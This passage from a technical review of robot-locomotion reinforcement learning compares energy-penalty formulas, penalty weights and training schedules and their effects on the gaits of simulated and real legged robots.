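Suppose the reward for the two motors is −(v − 1)² and training starts with forces of (2, −2), which cancel out. Both motors have the same effect on speed, so each update raises both forces by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at 4. Training ends at (2.5, −1.5), which reaches the target speed but takes a squared effort of 8.5, or 17 times the minimum.

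In that example every possible end point is equally good, but training a walking body can also end in a local optimum that is worse than other solutions. In the survival-bonus experiment by Reda and colleagues, described earlier, the two-legged walker fell forward with no bonus, walked with a bonus of 1 and stood still with a bonus of 5. The test left out the bonus, so it used the same reward as the no-bonus training. Even so, the policies trained without a bonus scored well below those trained with a bonus of 1. Falling forward was therefore a failure of search, since training missed a better solution to the same task.

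A rough calculation shows how a bonus can help at one size and hinder at another. Suppose that standing earns the bonus b at each step, that walking earns b + 1, and that an early attempt to walk either succeeds or ends at once in a fall. If q is the chance of a fall, the attempt beats standing only when

(1 − q)(b + 1) > b, or q < 1 / (b + 1)

With a bonus of 1, the attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time, but with a bonus of 5 it has to succeed more than five times in six, which is unlikely for a beginner. With no bonus, any attempt is better than standing, but staying upright brings no reward by itself. A body that throws itself forward gets some reward for progress immediately, while learning to balance increases the reward only much later.

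Even with a bonus of 5, a body that walked without falling would score higher than one that stood still, because it would collect both the bonus and the progress reward. Walking is hard to learn because the clumsy early steps score lower than standing.

Training data can keep a policy in the gait it has settled on. Algorithms such as TD3 store past experience in a replay buffer and update the policy on samples from it. Xing and colleagues point out that the buffer fills with states the policy has visited, so a walker that scoots gets almost no updates about how to act while upright. Adding the controller's recordings puts upright states into the buffer. The policy then learns which actions score well in those states, rather than copying the controller's actions.

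Their measurements of torso height broadly support this account. After 200,000 training steps, the torso was about 1.23 metres high with the recordings and 0.20 metres without them. However, torso height without the recordings rose from about 0.19 metres at 25,000 steps to about 0.8 metres at 100,000 and then collapsed, which fits a simple trap less neatly. Xing and colleagues attribute part of the early height to random starting positions and random exploration. Scooting also earned about as much reward as walking in this task, so the replay buffer can help explain which of two similarly rewarded gaits emerged, but not why a gait with lower reward survived.

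Varied experience can also get a policy out of a local optimum. Policies that output target angles were especially likely to get stuck standing still. Reda and colleagues dealt with this in the two-legged walker by training it from a wider range of starting positions for 180,000 steps before switching to the standard start. Standing still is harder to learn when the body starts off balance.

### Stronger and tougher than a real body

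Simulated bodies can do things that would exhaust or injure an animal. The best-studied difference between the two is strength. In the two-motor example, reducing the limit on each force from 3 to 1 removes most of the wasteful solutions and lowers the highest squared effort from 13 to 1. At a limit of 0.5, the only solution left is to split the force evenly between the motors. Below that, the body cannot reach the target speed.

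In the thesis *Learning locomotion*, Abdolhosseini (2019) multiplied the default torque limits of simulated walking bodies by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained policies with PPO. According to Reda and colleagues, higher limits led to higher rewards, and policies with lower limits were more likely to get stuck in a local optimum. Policies failed to walk at all when the limits fell below a certain threshold.

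Strong motors therefore make a gait easier to find but can make the finished gait less realistic. A strong body can recover from a bad step, so more of its early attempts make progress, but it can also move in ways that no animal could. Abdolhosseini started with strong motors and gradually weakened them during training. The resulting movement was more realistic and performed no worse. This suggests that weak motors had mainly made a gait hard to find, since the bodies could walk at the realistic limits once they had learned how.

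*Learning to Get Up* (2022) uses the same idea for standing up from the floor. Its premise is that people usually get up slowly and without much force, whereas learned policies tend to be erratic and far too energetic. It speculates that the characters' strong motors are the cause. The policy first learns to get up by any means with a strong character, then adapts to a series of weaker ones. Robotics engineers sometimes start with tight limits instead and relax them later, so that the policy first learns reliable control at low force. The best schedule probably depends on whether finding a gait or controlling it is harder.

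Fatigue is another missing constraint. In the standard benchmarks, a motor can deliver its maximum torque on every step of an episode and be just as strong at the end. *Discovering Fatigued Movements for Virtual Character Animation* (2023) made the torque limits depend on how hard each joint had recently worked. The characters adapted to different rates of fatigue and rest, and found realistic ways to recover without any recordings of tired people. Behaviour that looks like a matter of style can evidently come from a physical limit. (Muscles and tendons impose further limits, which the torque motors in these models leave out.)

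Simulations usually leave out injury as well. A walker that drags its torso along the ground isn't hurt, and a HalfCheetah that lands on its back can keep going. Designers of real robots have to add penalties for harmful movements by hand. The *Isaac Sim-to-Real* project, for example, penalized hard landings and driving joints to their limits.

Simulators also simplify contact with the ground. They commonly treat the foot and floor as rigid or nearly rigid shapes with a fixed coefficient of friction, so a gait may rely on sliding or tapping that real surfaces do not allow. Xing and colleagues may have seen this on the real Go2. One of their comparison policies, trained to imitate the controller's motion, looked much like the others in simulation but shuffled its feet on the robot. Their hardware trials were informal, and contact is only one of several differences between simulation and hardware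 that could have caused the shuffling.

An energy cost can stand in for some of these missing limits. It discourages extreme torque even if the motors can produce it. It doesn't correct an inaccurate friction model, and it discourages harmful movements only if they also take effort.

### Strange by reward or by accident

A strange gait may score as well as any other under the reward as written, or it may be a poor solution that training failed to improve. These cases can be told apart by using the same reward to score the strange gait and an ordinary gait for the same body. If the ordinary gait scores higher, training failed; otherwise, the fault lies in the reward.

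Heess and colleagues had only indirect evidence of this kind, from differences in final reward between random seeds. The experiments in this section allow more direct comparisons.

| Strange behaviour | Comparison | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Walker falls forward (Reda and colleagues) | Policies trained with a bonus of 1 score higher on the same reward | Failed search |
| Walker scoots on its torso (Xing and colleagues) | Upright walking earns a similar reward | Tie in the reward |
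| Go2 vibrates its legs (Xing and colleagues) | Trotting earns a similar reward | Tie in the reward |
| Go2 fails to complete a barrel roll (Xing and colleagues) | With recordings added, it completes the roll under the same reward | Failed search |
| Motors switch between extremes (Seyde and colleagues) | Extreme-only policies do about as well as ordinary ones when effort is free | Free effort |

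The HalfCheetah that ran on its back is harder to classify. Irpan judged its gait a local optimum, and he is probably right, but he reported no matched comparison.

As a regularizer, an energy cost is well suited to choosing between two equally fast gaits, because it favours the one that uses less energy. That may not be the gait the designer wanted. Xing and colleagues did not measure whether scooting takes more energy than walking, so we can't assume that an energy cost would have made their walker walk instead of scoot.

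If the strange gait earns more progress reward than the ordinary one, a small torque penalty is not enough to make the ordinary gait score higher. Suppose the strange gait earns 1.2 per step with a squared torque of 10, and the ordinary gait earns 1.0 with a squared torque of 2. The ordinary gait has the higher total reward only when the penalty weight exceeds 0.2 / 8, or 0.025. With such a weight, the designer gives up some speed to get the ordinary gait.

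Failed searches are the hardest case. The ordinary gait already scores higher than the one training found, so raising its score further may change nothing if training never reaches it. An energy cost might help if it exceeds the bad gait's reward for progress. But the nearest improvement might then be to lie still, which uses less energy than any gait.

Seyde and colleagues found that this danger is real. They made the reward in several tasks harder to discover by removing credit for partial success. On the walker and quadruped, for example, any step that would have earned less than 0.5 out of a possible 1 now earned nothing. They also subtracted a squared action cost that reached 0.5 per step with every motor at full force. Ordinary policies then failed to solve the tasks, learning instead to minimize the action cost and ending with a total reward of about zero. Policies that could use only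 full force solved them. Their action cost was always at its maximum, so it could not discourage them from exploring.

These penalties were large and the rewards unusually sparse, so the result shows a risk in hard cases and isn't typical. With the normal rewards, penalizing large actions and sudden changes made the quadruped's torques smaller and smoother, as designers intend. However, its score on the original reward could fall, and the new gaits were only slightly more robust to sensor faults. On the humanoid walking task, whose standard reward already includes a penalty on actions, some motors still switched between extremes, and which ones varied from run to run.

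## Ways to measure energy in a reward

The examples so far have mostly measured effort by squared torque. Current rewards also use several other formulas called "energy", and each leaves some kind of effort unpenalized.

An electric motor uses energy in two main ways. It does mechanical work at a rate of τq̇ watts, where τ is the torque on the joint and q̇ is the joint's angular velocity. This power is positive when the motor drives the joint in the direction it is moving and negative when the motor brakes it. The current that produces the torque also heats the motor's windings, whether or not the joint moves.

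### One joint under seven formulas

Suppose a motor supports a load by exerting a torque τ of 10 N·m on a joint. It can hold the load still, lower it at a steady 2 rad/s, or raise it at the same speed. The heat values in the table come from the formula 0.3τ² watts, an estimate that *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses for the A1, a small four-legged robot.

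| Cost | Formula | Hold | Lower | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | τ² | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Absolute torque | \|τ\| | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Signed power | τq̇ | 0 W | −20 W | 20 W |
| Absolute power | \|τq̇\| | 0 W | 20 W | 20 W |
| Positive power only | max(τq̇, 0) | 0 W | 0 W | 20 W |
| Winding heat | 0.3τ² | 30 W | 30 W | 30 W |
| Work plus heat | max(τq̇ + 0.3τ², 0) | 30 W | 10 W | 50 W |

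The torque and heat formulas give the same cost for raising, holding, and lowering the load. Under the three power formulas, holding the load has no cost, even for a robot that stands in a deep crouch all day, though a real motor would draw current the whole time. The formulas differ most on lowering, which can earn a reward, cost nothing, or cost as much as raising.

### Torque penalties

The usual argument for squared torque is that it tracks heat. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) uses it as a proxy for energy for this reason. The heat in a winding is proportional to the square of the current, and the current is proportional to the motor's torque. *SurGE* (2026), a method for designing legged robots with springs, writes the relation out:

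heat = τₘ² R / K²

Here τₘ is the torque at the motor, R is the winding's resistance, and K is the torque the motor produces per ampere.

Gears complicate this, because a motor driving a joint through a gearbox with ratio r needs to produce only 1/r of the joint torque. In terms of joint torque, the heat is therefore τ²R/(r²K²). *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) includes this term in its reward. The paper's robot, Tytan, has a knee mechanism whose ratio varies between 0.8 and 9 as the leg bends. Based on the paper's motor data, exerting 10 N·m at that knee produces about 171 W of heat at the lowest ratio and 1.4 W at the highest, although the squared joint torque is 100 in both cases.

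A penalty on squared torque applies even when a joint holds still, so it discourages static effort and favours straight legs, which support the body's weight with little torque at the knee. It also favours splitting the load evenly between motors, as in the earlier two-motor example. A penalty on absolute torque doesn't favour any particular split, but it still discourages motors from pushing against each other.

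In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) use the sum of absolute torques to approximate the current drawn from the battery. They argue that mechanical power underestimates the current when a motor pushes hard but barely moves, and that the absolute value accounts for the current drawn when the motor pushes in either direction. They acknowledge that the sum ignores differences in motors and gears, and suggest adding a coefficient for each joint where these are known.

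The objection to mechanical power is sound, but absolute torque is also an imperfect measure of energy use. Torque is proportional to the current in the motor's windings, while a stationary motor turns most of the power it draws into heat, which grows with the square of that current. Doubling a stationary motor's torque therefore doubles the penalty but roughly quadruples the power it draws from the battery.

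### Signed, absolute and positive power

The best-known experiment on energy costs and gait is by Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. The energy term printed in their paper is signed:

r_energy = −(τ₁q̇₁ + τ₂q̇₂ + … + τ₁₂q̇₁₂)

The sum covers the robot's 12 motors. The description in words also multiplies torque by joint speed and adds the results, with no absolute value and no lower limit of zero. Taken literally, the formula increases the reward whenever a motor brakes, and braking at one joint can cancel work at another.

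Conservation of energy limits how much an agent can gain this way. In steady walking on level ground, the body ends each stride with the same kinetic and potential energy as it started with. If the motors do positive work W⁺ and absorb W⁻ during the stride, the difference must equal L, the energy lost to impacts, sliding and friction:

W⁺ − W⁻ = L

The three power formulas then add up to different totals over a stride.

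| Formula | Total over a stride |
|---|---|
| Signed power | L |
| Positive power only | L + W⁻ |
| Absolute power | L + 2W⁻ |

On level ground, then, an agent cannot gain reward indefinitely from signed power, but a lot of wasted motion goes unpenalized. Suppose a motor does 5 J of work to swing a leg and absorbs 5 J to stop it. Signed power gives a total of 0 J, positive power 5 J and absolute power 10 J. An agent could shake its leg in the air indefinitely without penalty under the signed formula. Tapping the ground would still be penalized, because each impact loses energy.

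Going downhill is an exception, since gravity keeps supplying energy for the motors to absorb. The extra reward would have been small in Fu and colleagues' set-up. A 12 kg robot losing height at 0.1 metres per second releases about 12 W. If its motors absorbed all of that, the energy weight of 0.04 would turn it into a reward of about 0.5 per step, while the survival bonus was at least 7.5. Fu and colleagues also found that torque, changes in torque, joint speed and foot slip all fell during training, although the reward included none of these. The energy term may have caused much of this, but learning to walk steadily could also have contributed.

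Taking the absolute value of power removes the reward for braking, but the result depends on whether it is taken before or after summing over the joints. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), which trained the four-legged robot Minitaur, adds up the signed power of all the motors and then takes the absolute value. If one joint produces 20 W while another absorbs 20 W, the penalty is zero. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) takes the absolute value for each joint before summing, which gives 40 W for the same motion.

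Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, also take the absolute value of each joint's power, reasoning that a motor does not recharge the battery when its torque opposes the motion. That is a good argument against rewarding braking, but it supports a penalty of zero rather than the full 20 W that absolute power assigns in the one-joint example.

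*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) argues for penalizing only positive work. Passive dynamic walkers, which are unpowered machines that walk down shallow slopes, absorb energy when the knee locks straight. A humanoid also has to absorb energy to steady its torso. Penalizing absolute power would discourage this absorption as strongly as it discourages active pushing.

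A penalty on positive work still discourages braking indirectly, because the motors must later replace the energy they absorb. Absolute power counts that energy twice, when the motors absorb it and again when they replace it, while positive power counts only the replacement. In data from Choi and colleagues, the baseline humanoid, commanded to walk at 1 m/s, did 0.327 of positive work and 0.121 of negative work in cost-of-transport units. That gait would score about 0.21 with signed power, 0.33 with positive power and 0.45 with absolute power. Choi and colleagues penalized positive work only early in training, then phased the penalty out, and their reported cost of transport uses absolute power.

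### Adding work and heat

A formula that includes both mechanical work and winding heat avoids the worst loopholes. It penalizes holding a load as well as raising it, and it limits the credit for braking. Yang and colleagues add work and heat for each motor and set any negative sum to zero. Braking can therefore offset a motor's own heat, but it can't produce a reward or offset another motor's work.

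How much energy a reward should credit back for braking depends on the hardware. In *An Overview on Principles for Energy Efficient Robot Locomotion*, Kashiri, Abate and colleagues (2018) note that robots rarely recover electricity from braking, probably because heavily geared motors lose too much of it. The MIT Cheetah, whose motors drive the legs almost directly, is an exception. Bjelonic and colleagues include a recovery coefficient, which is 0 for the robot ANYmal and 0.3 for Tytan and a smaller robot. By their formula, Tytan's hip motor produces about 9.5 W of heat when exerting 10 N·m. Lowering a load with that torque at 2 rad/s would then draw 3.5 W, and raising it would draw 29.5 W. *Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Lunar Gravity* (2025) sets recovery to zero because its robot's electronics cannot return power to the battery.

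Some formulas count losses but not useful work. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalize heat in the motor windings and friction in the joints. Their formula gives nearly the same value for raising a load as for lowering it, and it doesn't directly count energy lost when the feet hit the ground. This single physical quantity replaces separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, so there is one weight to tune instead of three with different units. In their tests, a policy trained with the power term used 12.0 W, against 15.5 W for policies with the three separate penalties, at about the same error in speed. The comparison favours the power term somewhat, since they measured power with the same formula they had used as the penalty in training.

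The energy formula used in training can differ from the one used to evaluate the gait. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) trains with a penalty on mechanical power, then adds winding and gear losses when it analyses the finished gait. A policy can therefore do well on the training penalty yet waste energy through losses that the penalty omits. The reward also penalizes squared torque, which would discourage some of these losses.

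### Energy per second and energy per metre

Each of these formulas gives a penalty at one moment. Adding up the penalties over an episode of fixed length penalizes energy use per second, whereas cost of transport measures it per metre, so the two favour different speeds.

Suppose a robot uses 50 W to stand and an extra 20v² watts to move at speed v.

| Speed (m/s) | Energy per second (J) | Energy per metre (J) |
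|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | undefined |
| 0.5 | 55 | 110 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1.6 | 101 | 63 |
| 2.0 | 130 | 65 |
| 3.0 | 230 | 77 |

The robot uses the least energy per second when it stands still. At speed v, it uses 50/v + 20v joules per metre, which is lowest at √(50/20), or about 1.6 m/s. Below that speed, it uses more energy per metre because it draws the constant 50 W for longer. If the task is to cover a fixed distance, subtracting an energy penalty at every time step has the same effect as penalizing energy per metre, because the penalties are summed over the whole trip.

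Without the fixed 50 W, the energy used per metre would be 20v, and the slowest speed would again use the least. Real robots have a large fixed power draw. According to Kashiri and colleagues, the electronics of the humanoid Walk-Man use about 387 W. At its slow walking speed of 0.2 m/s, that comes to 1,935 J per metre before the motors use any energy, and doubling the speed would halve it. A reward based only on motor power omits this energy, so a policy free to choose its own speed would tend to walk more slowly than is best for the battery.

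Many rewards remove the robot's freedom to choose its speed by commanding one. At a single speed, energy per metre is energy per second divided by a constant. *DeepTransition* (2023) treats its power penalty as roughly equivalent to a penalty on cost of transport because the robot's average speed stayed the same.

The choice of energy measure matters again when one policy must follow many commanded speeds. Motor power rises with speed, so with a weight that suits a slow walk, the energy penalty can outweigh the task reward at a run. Liang and colleagues found that a fixed weight on energy per second usually worked only within a narrow range of speeds, so they divided the energy term by the robot's movement. Bjelonic and colleagues multiply energy per second by 1/(v² + 1), where v is the commanded speed, because they expect losses to grow roughly with the square of speed.

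Dividing energy by distance also causes problems. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that a policy could lower its cost of transport by steering around obstacles. For example, crossing rough ground might take 100 J over 10 metres, while a detour takes 120 J over 15 metres. The detour uses more energy in total but less per metre (8 J instead of 10 J). The ratio also grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so Choi and colleagues left episodes shorter than 0.5 metres out of their cost-of-transport figures and counted failures to make progress separately.

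Which speed goes in the denominator matters too. Yang and colleagues divide by the commanded speed, which the policy cannot change. Liang and colleagues use the measured speed, so moving faster than commanded can lower the energy cost, although it also reduces the reward for matching the command. Their energy term is

exp(−Σ|τ||q̇| / (1000|v| + 500|ω|))

where v is the forward speed and ω is the turning rate. Including the turning rate avoids dividing by zero when the robot turns on the spot. The exponential keeps the term between 0 and 1, however much power the motors use. Because the term never goes negative, falling early to escape the energy cost does not pay. The drawback is a weak incentive at high power. Cutting the fraction inside the exponential from 5 to 4 raises the term by only about 0.01, while cutting it from 1 to 0 raises it by 0.63.

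### Metabolic cost

Muscles need different formulas from motors. Kashiri and colleagues put the efficiency of muscle at 20 to 25%, so a muscle raising the load in the one-joint example would use 80 to 100 W of metabolic power to produce 20 W of mechanical power. Muscles also use energy to hold a force without moving, when their mechanical power is zero.

The same review describes a simple model by Faraji and colleagues that estimates the metabolic cost of walking from several parts, including swinging the leg, balancing the torso, redirecting the body's motion at each step, lifting the foot clear of the ground and supporting the body's weight. The model uses a constant muscle efficiency to convert mechanical work into metabolic energy. It predicts that cost rises by 5.21 W/kg per square metre of step width, while the measured figure is 6.40.

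These parts apply only to walking, so the model could not properly score a humanoid sliding on its hips. More detailed models estimate each muscle's heat and work from its activation, force and shortening speed. They work for any movement, but only if the simulated body has muscles. Whether people minimize metabolic energy or something else, such as muscle activation, is a separate question.

### Smoothness terms

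Penalties on joint acceleration and on the change in action between timesteps measure smoothness, not energy, though rewards often include them alongside energy terms. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) labels its joint-acceleration term an "effort" penalty.

In the one-joint example, torque and joint speed are constant in all three cases, so joint acceleration is zero. If the policy outputs torques, the change in action is also zero. Smoothness terms therefore don't penalize holding, lowering or raising the load, even though raising it takes 20 W of mechanical power. Conversely, a joint-acceleration term penalizes a leg that swings like a pendulum with its motor off, even though the swing uses no motor energy.

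Energy and smoothness penalties overlap when a motor switches rapidly between extremes, since that is both jerky and wasteful. A smoothness term penalizes the switching directly, but signed power may miss it. Aractingi and colleagues use a power term for energy and a separate penalty on changes in the target joint angles to prevent vibration.

In one humanoid experiment, the robot's gait became smoother but used slightly more torque. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, adjusted the penalties on fast-moving joints and, in one long training run, cut joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with a baseline. Mechanical power fell by 43%, but torque rose by 6%, because the policy moved its joints more slowly without pushing any less. This gait would have scored slightly worse than the baseline under a torque penalty but much better under a power penalty. In a repeat with three random seeds,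 joint acceleration fell by only 7.2%, which was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

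## How large the energy cost should be

Whichever energy formula a designer uses, the result also depends on the penalty weight, λ. Suppose the reward in the two-motor example, with its target speed of 1, is

r = −|u₁ + u₂ − 1| − λ(u₁² + u₂²)

Any λ above zero favours an even split, which reaches a speed v with a squared effort of v²/2. The best speed then maximizes −|v − 1| − λv²/2. Below the target speed of 1, increasing v raises the task reward at a rate of 1 and the penalty at a rate of λv. The best speed therefore stays at 1, with forces of (0.5, 0.5), until λ exceeds 1, after which it equals 1/λ.

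Real bodies also spend some effort whenever they move, however slowly, for example to lift their feet. If this fixed effort is 1.5, moving at the target speed takes a total effort of 2 and scores −2λ. Standing still scores −1, so it becomes the best option once λ exceeds 0.5.

A very small λ favours the right solution, but training may take too long to reach it. If each training update changes each force by 0.01 times the slope of the reward, the task reward changes both forces by the same amount, so only the penalty narrows the gap between them.

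| λ | Best speed, no fixed effort | Best speed, fixed effort of 1.5 | Updates needed to halve the gap between the forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | about 35,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | about 3,500 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | about 350 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | about 57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | about 17 |

At λ = 0.001, switching from forces of (3, −2) to the even split raises the reward by only 0.0125, which noise in training can easily hide. Between about 0.01 and 0.5, the penalty removes the waste without reducing the speed. Above 0.5, the agent stops. If there is no fixed effort, it instead slows down once λ passes 1.

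The penalty doesn't lower the speed in the middle range because this task reward has a sharp peak at the target. If the task reward were −(v − 1)² and there were no fixed effort, the best speed would be 2/(2 + λ), so a λ of 0.1 would lower it to about 0.95. Most rewards for matching a commanded velocity have a rounded peak like this one, so any penalty is likely to reduce accuracy slightly.

### The useful range in practice

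Peri and colleagues tested different weights for the energy cost on a simulated dog with 38 motors. When the dog had to run, weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar task rewards but different torques, while a weight of 0.1 made it crawl. However, 0.1 worked well when the dog had to walk. On a humanoid that had to sit, 0.01 and 0.1 worked equally well.

The change from one outcome to another can be abrupt. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a simulated Minitaur on rough ground. It was rewarded for forward speed and penalized for motor power and for its legs hitting its body. In one version the speed reward had no upper limit, and in another it stopped increasing at a target speed. The table gives the results for a target of 0.3 m/s, averaged over four random seeds.

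| Penalty weight | Speed with no limit on the reward (m/s) | Speed with the limit (m/s) | Penalty with the limit (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 155 |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 | 0.46 | 213 |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 | 0.54 | 430 |

With no limit on the reward, the robot either stood still or ran to the end of the course. The two-motor example behaves the same way if the task reward is the speed and moving has a fixed effort of 1.5. The best speed is then 1/λ until the weight λ reaches about 0.58, where it drops from 1.73 to zero, so no weight makes a speed of 1 the best choice. Limiting the reward makes moderate speeds possible, but the robot still exceeded the target speed at the lower weights, because a margin keeps brief slowdowns from taking it below the target.

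Sometimes a search finds no good weight for the energy cost. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. The low weights didn't reduce energy use, and the high ones caused frequent falls.

The trade-off can also be gradual. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 robot to follow velocity commands over rough terrain with a penalty on absolute mechanical power. Raising the penalty's weight steadily lowered both the cost of transport and the difficulty of the terrain the robot could cross, but the robot learned to walk at every weight they tested. They chose 0.008, the highest weight that still allowed good progress over rough terrain. At that weight, the penalty for using 100 W is 0.8 per step, compared with a reward of 1.5 for perfect tracking.

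A weight is therefore meaningful only alongside the units of the energy cost and the size of the task reward. When Kordos and colleagues moved their method to two other four-legged robots, they scaled the weight in proportion to the robot's mass. (Liang and colleagues offer a different guideline, covered with their gait experiments.)

Energy use alone can also be a misleading way to compare weights, because an agent that does less of the task uses less energy. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) therefore compares energy only between attempts that climbed the same number of steps. It starts from one policy trained without an energy penalty, then continues training five copies with weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Mean energy for climbing one step fell from 740 J at a weight of 0 to 505 J at 8. Reliability fell mostly at the low weights,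 then held steady until the penalty became large. The robot's final policy used a weight of 4, which saved only 11% of the energy.

### Raising the penalty during training

As with a large survival bonus, a policy can end up standing still even at a weight where moving would score higher. In the two-motor example with a fixed effort of 1.5 and λ = 0.4, moving at the target speed scores −0.8 and standing scores −1. But a policy early in training that reaches a speed of only 0.2 scores about −1.4. Moving scores higher than standing only above a speed of about 0.7, so a policy that improves by small changes may never reach that speed. At λ = 0.1, a speed of just over 0.15 is enough. Training can therefore start with a small penalty and increase it once the agent moves well.

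Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, used such a schedule for ANYmal. They observed that low penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural motion, while high penalties made the robot stand still. Their method has three steps:

1. Multiply every penalty by a factor k, which starts at 0.3. The penalties cover torque, joint speed, foot slip and several other quantities, but the terms for following the velocity command keep their full weight.
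2. After each training iteration, replace k with k^0.997. The factor rises to 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000.
3. Watch the first hundred or so iterations, and lower the starting value if the robot tends to stand still.

On the real robot, the finished policy used less mechanical power than the best existing controller (78.1 W against 97.3 W) and followed random commands more accurately. That controller was hand-designed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

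Other schedules differ in what triggers the increase. Kordos and colleagues raised their weight linearly over 12,000 iterations. *Hold My Beer* (2025), a project on steady humanoid walking, ties the increase to how long episodes last. It scales all negative reward terms by a factor that starts at 0.5, grows by 0.01% at a time when episodes last longer than 2.1 seconds, and shrinks by the same proportion when the robot falls so early that they last less than 0.4 seconds. It takes about 6,900 increases for the factor to reach its maximum of 1. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* instead makes early training easier by physically supporting the body.

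All these schedules depend on a sensible final weight, and on small changes being enough to turn the gait learned under a light penalty into a good one. If early training produces a hop, a heavier penalty may only produce a hop that uses less energy.

### Requiring a level of performance

Designers often find it easier to state how well the agent must do the task than to choose a weight. Bohez and colleagues therefore minimized the energy cost subject to a minimum task reward. Training maximizes

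μ × (task reward − required reward) − energy cost

where μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. It starts high, so the policy first learns the task with little regard for energy. Once the task reward exceeds the required level, μ falls and energy counts for more. If the reward drops below the level, μ rises again. Dividing the expression by μ shows that 1/μ plays the role of the penalty weight, so the method searches for λ automatically.

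With a single μ, the Minitaur swung between moving too slowly and moving too fast before it settled. Bohez and colleagues reduced the swings by letting μ depend on the robot's current state. For a target of 0.3 m/s, the resulting policy moved at 0.34 m/s with a penalty of 90 W, compared with 155 W for the best fixed weight. At a target of 0.1 m/s, however, one fixed weight came equally close with a lower penalty.

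The method gives up any performance above the required level if doing so saves energy. On two simulated humanoid tasks, Bohez and colleagues required a reward of 0.9 out of 1. In the second half of each episode, the walking policy earned 0.903, while a policy trained without a control penalty earned 0.984. The walking policy's control penalty was about a fifth lower than that of the unpenalized policy. The standing policy cut the penalty by almost 90% and still earned 0.998, because extra effort doesn't help a body stand. A designer who sets the level too low therefore gets a slower walk than necessary. If the level is too high to reach, μ stays high and energy use has little effect on training.

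Huang and colleagues reversed the constraint, maximizing the task reward while limiting energy. A policy trained the ordinary way used about 100 J in a 24-second episode at 0.1 m/s, so they tested limits from 20 to 100 J with ten seeds each. They chose 60 J, the lowest tested limit that kept the robot walking stably without slowing its training. On the real robot, the constrained policy used 1.75 W, compared with 3.91 W for a policy with a fixed penalty. A limit in joules is easier to interpret than a weight, but it still has to suit the task. Huang and colleagues used 70 J at 0.15 m/s and 80 J at 0.2 m/s, and they expected stair climbing to require a looser limit.

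*Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to choose how large the energy cost should be. Its method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains two policies together. One learns from the task reward alone. The other also tries to save energy, but is required to match the first policy's performance on the task. EIPO gives the task reward more weight when the energy-saving policy falls behind and shifts weight back to energy when it catches up.

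Mahankali and colleagues compared EIPO with fixed weights on a simulated Go1 robot that had to run as fast as possible, using three random seeds for each setting.

| Training method | Peak speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 |
| No energy cost | 2.12 |
| Eight fixed weights, from 0.0001 to 0.02 | 1.37 to 1.64 |

Even the smallest fixed weight reduced the peak speed by more than a quarter. EIPO's policy ran faster than the one trained on speed alone, so training on speed alone had not found the fastest gait. An energy cost can evidently help or hinder the search for a gait, as well as affect which gait scores best. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that EIPO did better because its weight changed during training. On rough terrain, a fixed weight of 0.005 also improved the task reward over training with no energy cost.

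The energy formula includes a survival bonus of 200 to stop the robot from ending episodes early. The penalty weight also multiplies this bonus, which complicates the comparison. At a weight of 0.02, the robot earns 4 per step for surviving and 2 for running at 2 m/s. This may have favoured slow, safe running at high weights, but at 0.0001 the bonus is only 0.02 per step, too small to explain the loss of speed.

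On the real robot, EIPO's policy reached about 2.5 m/s. A policy trained with a fixed weight of 0.01 reached about 1.5 m/s, and the policies trained without an energy cost looked too unsafe to try. EIPO relies on its task-only policy learning well enough to set a useful standard. It also still needs some tuning, since the initial weight was 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 for the other two tasks.

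### Removing the conflict from the energy gradient

Peri and colleagues' method, Projecting Energy Gradients (PEGrad), changes the training update itself. A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the policy's parameters change. PEGrad computes one gradient for the task loss, which falls as the task reward rises, and another for the energy cost. It then removes the part of the energy gradient that would affect the task. The update is

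d = −α g_R − β g_E⊥

g_E⊥ = g_E − [(g_R · g_E) / (g_R · g_R)] g_R

β = α × min(1, ‖g_R‖ / ‖g_E⊥‖)

Here g_R is the gradient of the task loss, g_E is the gradient of the energy cost, and α is the learning rate. The vector g_E⊥ is the part of g_E at right angles to g_R, so a small step along it leaves the task reward almost unchanged. The formula for β keeps the energy step no larger than the task step.

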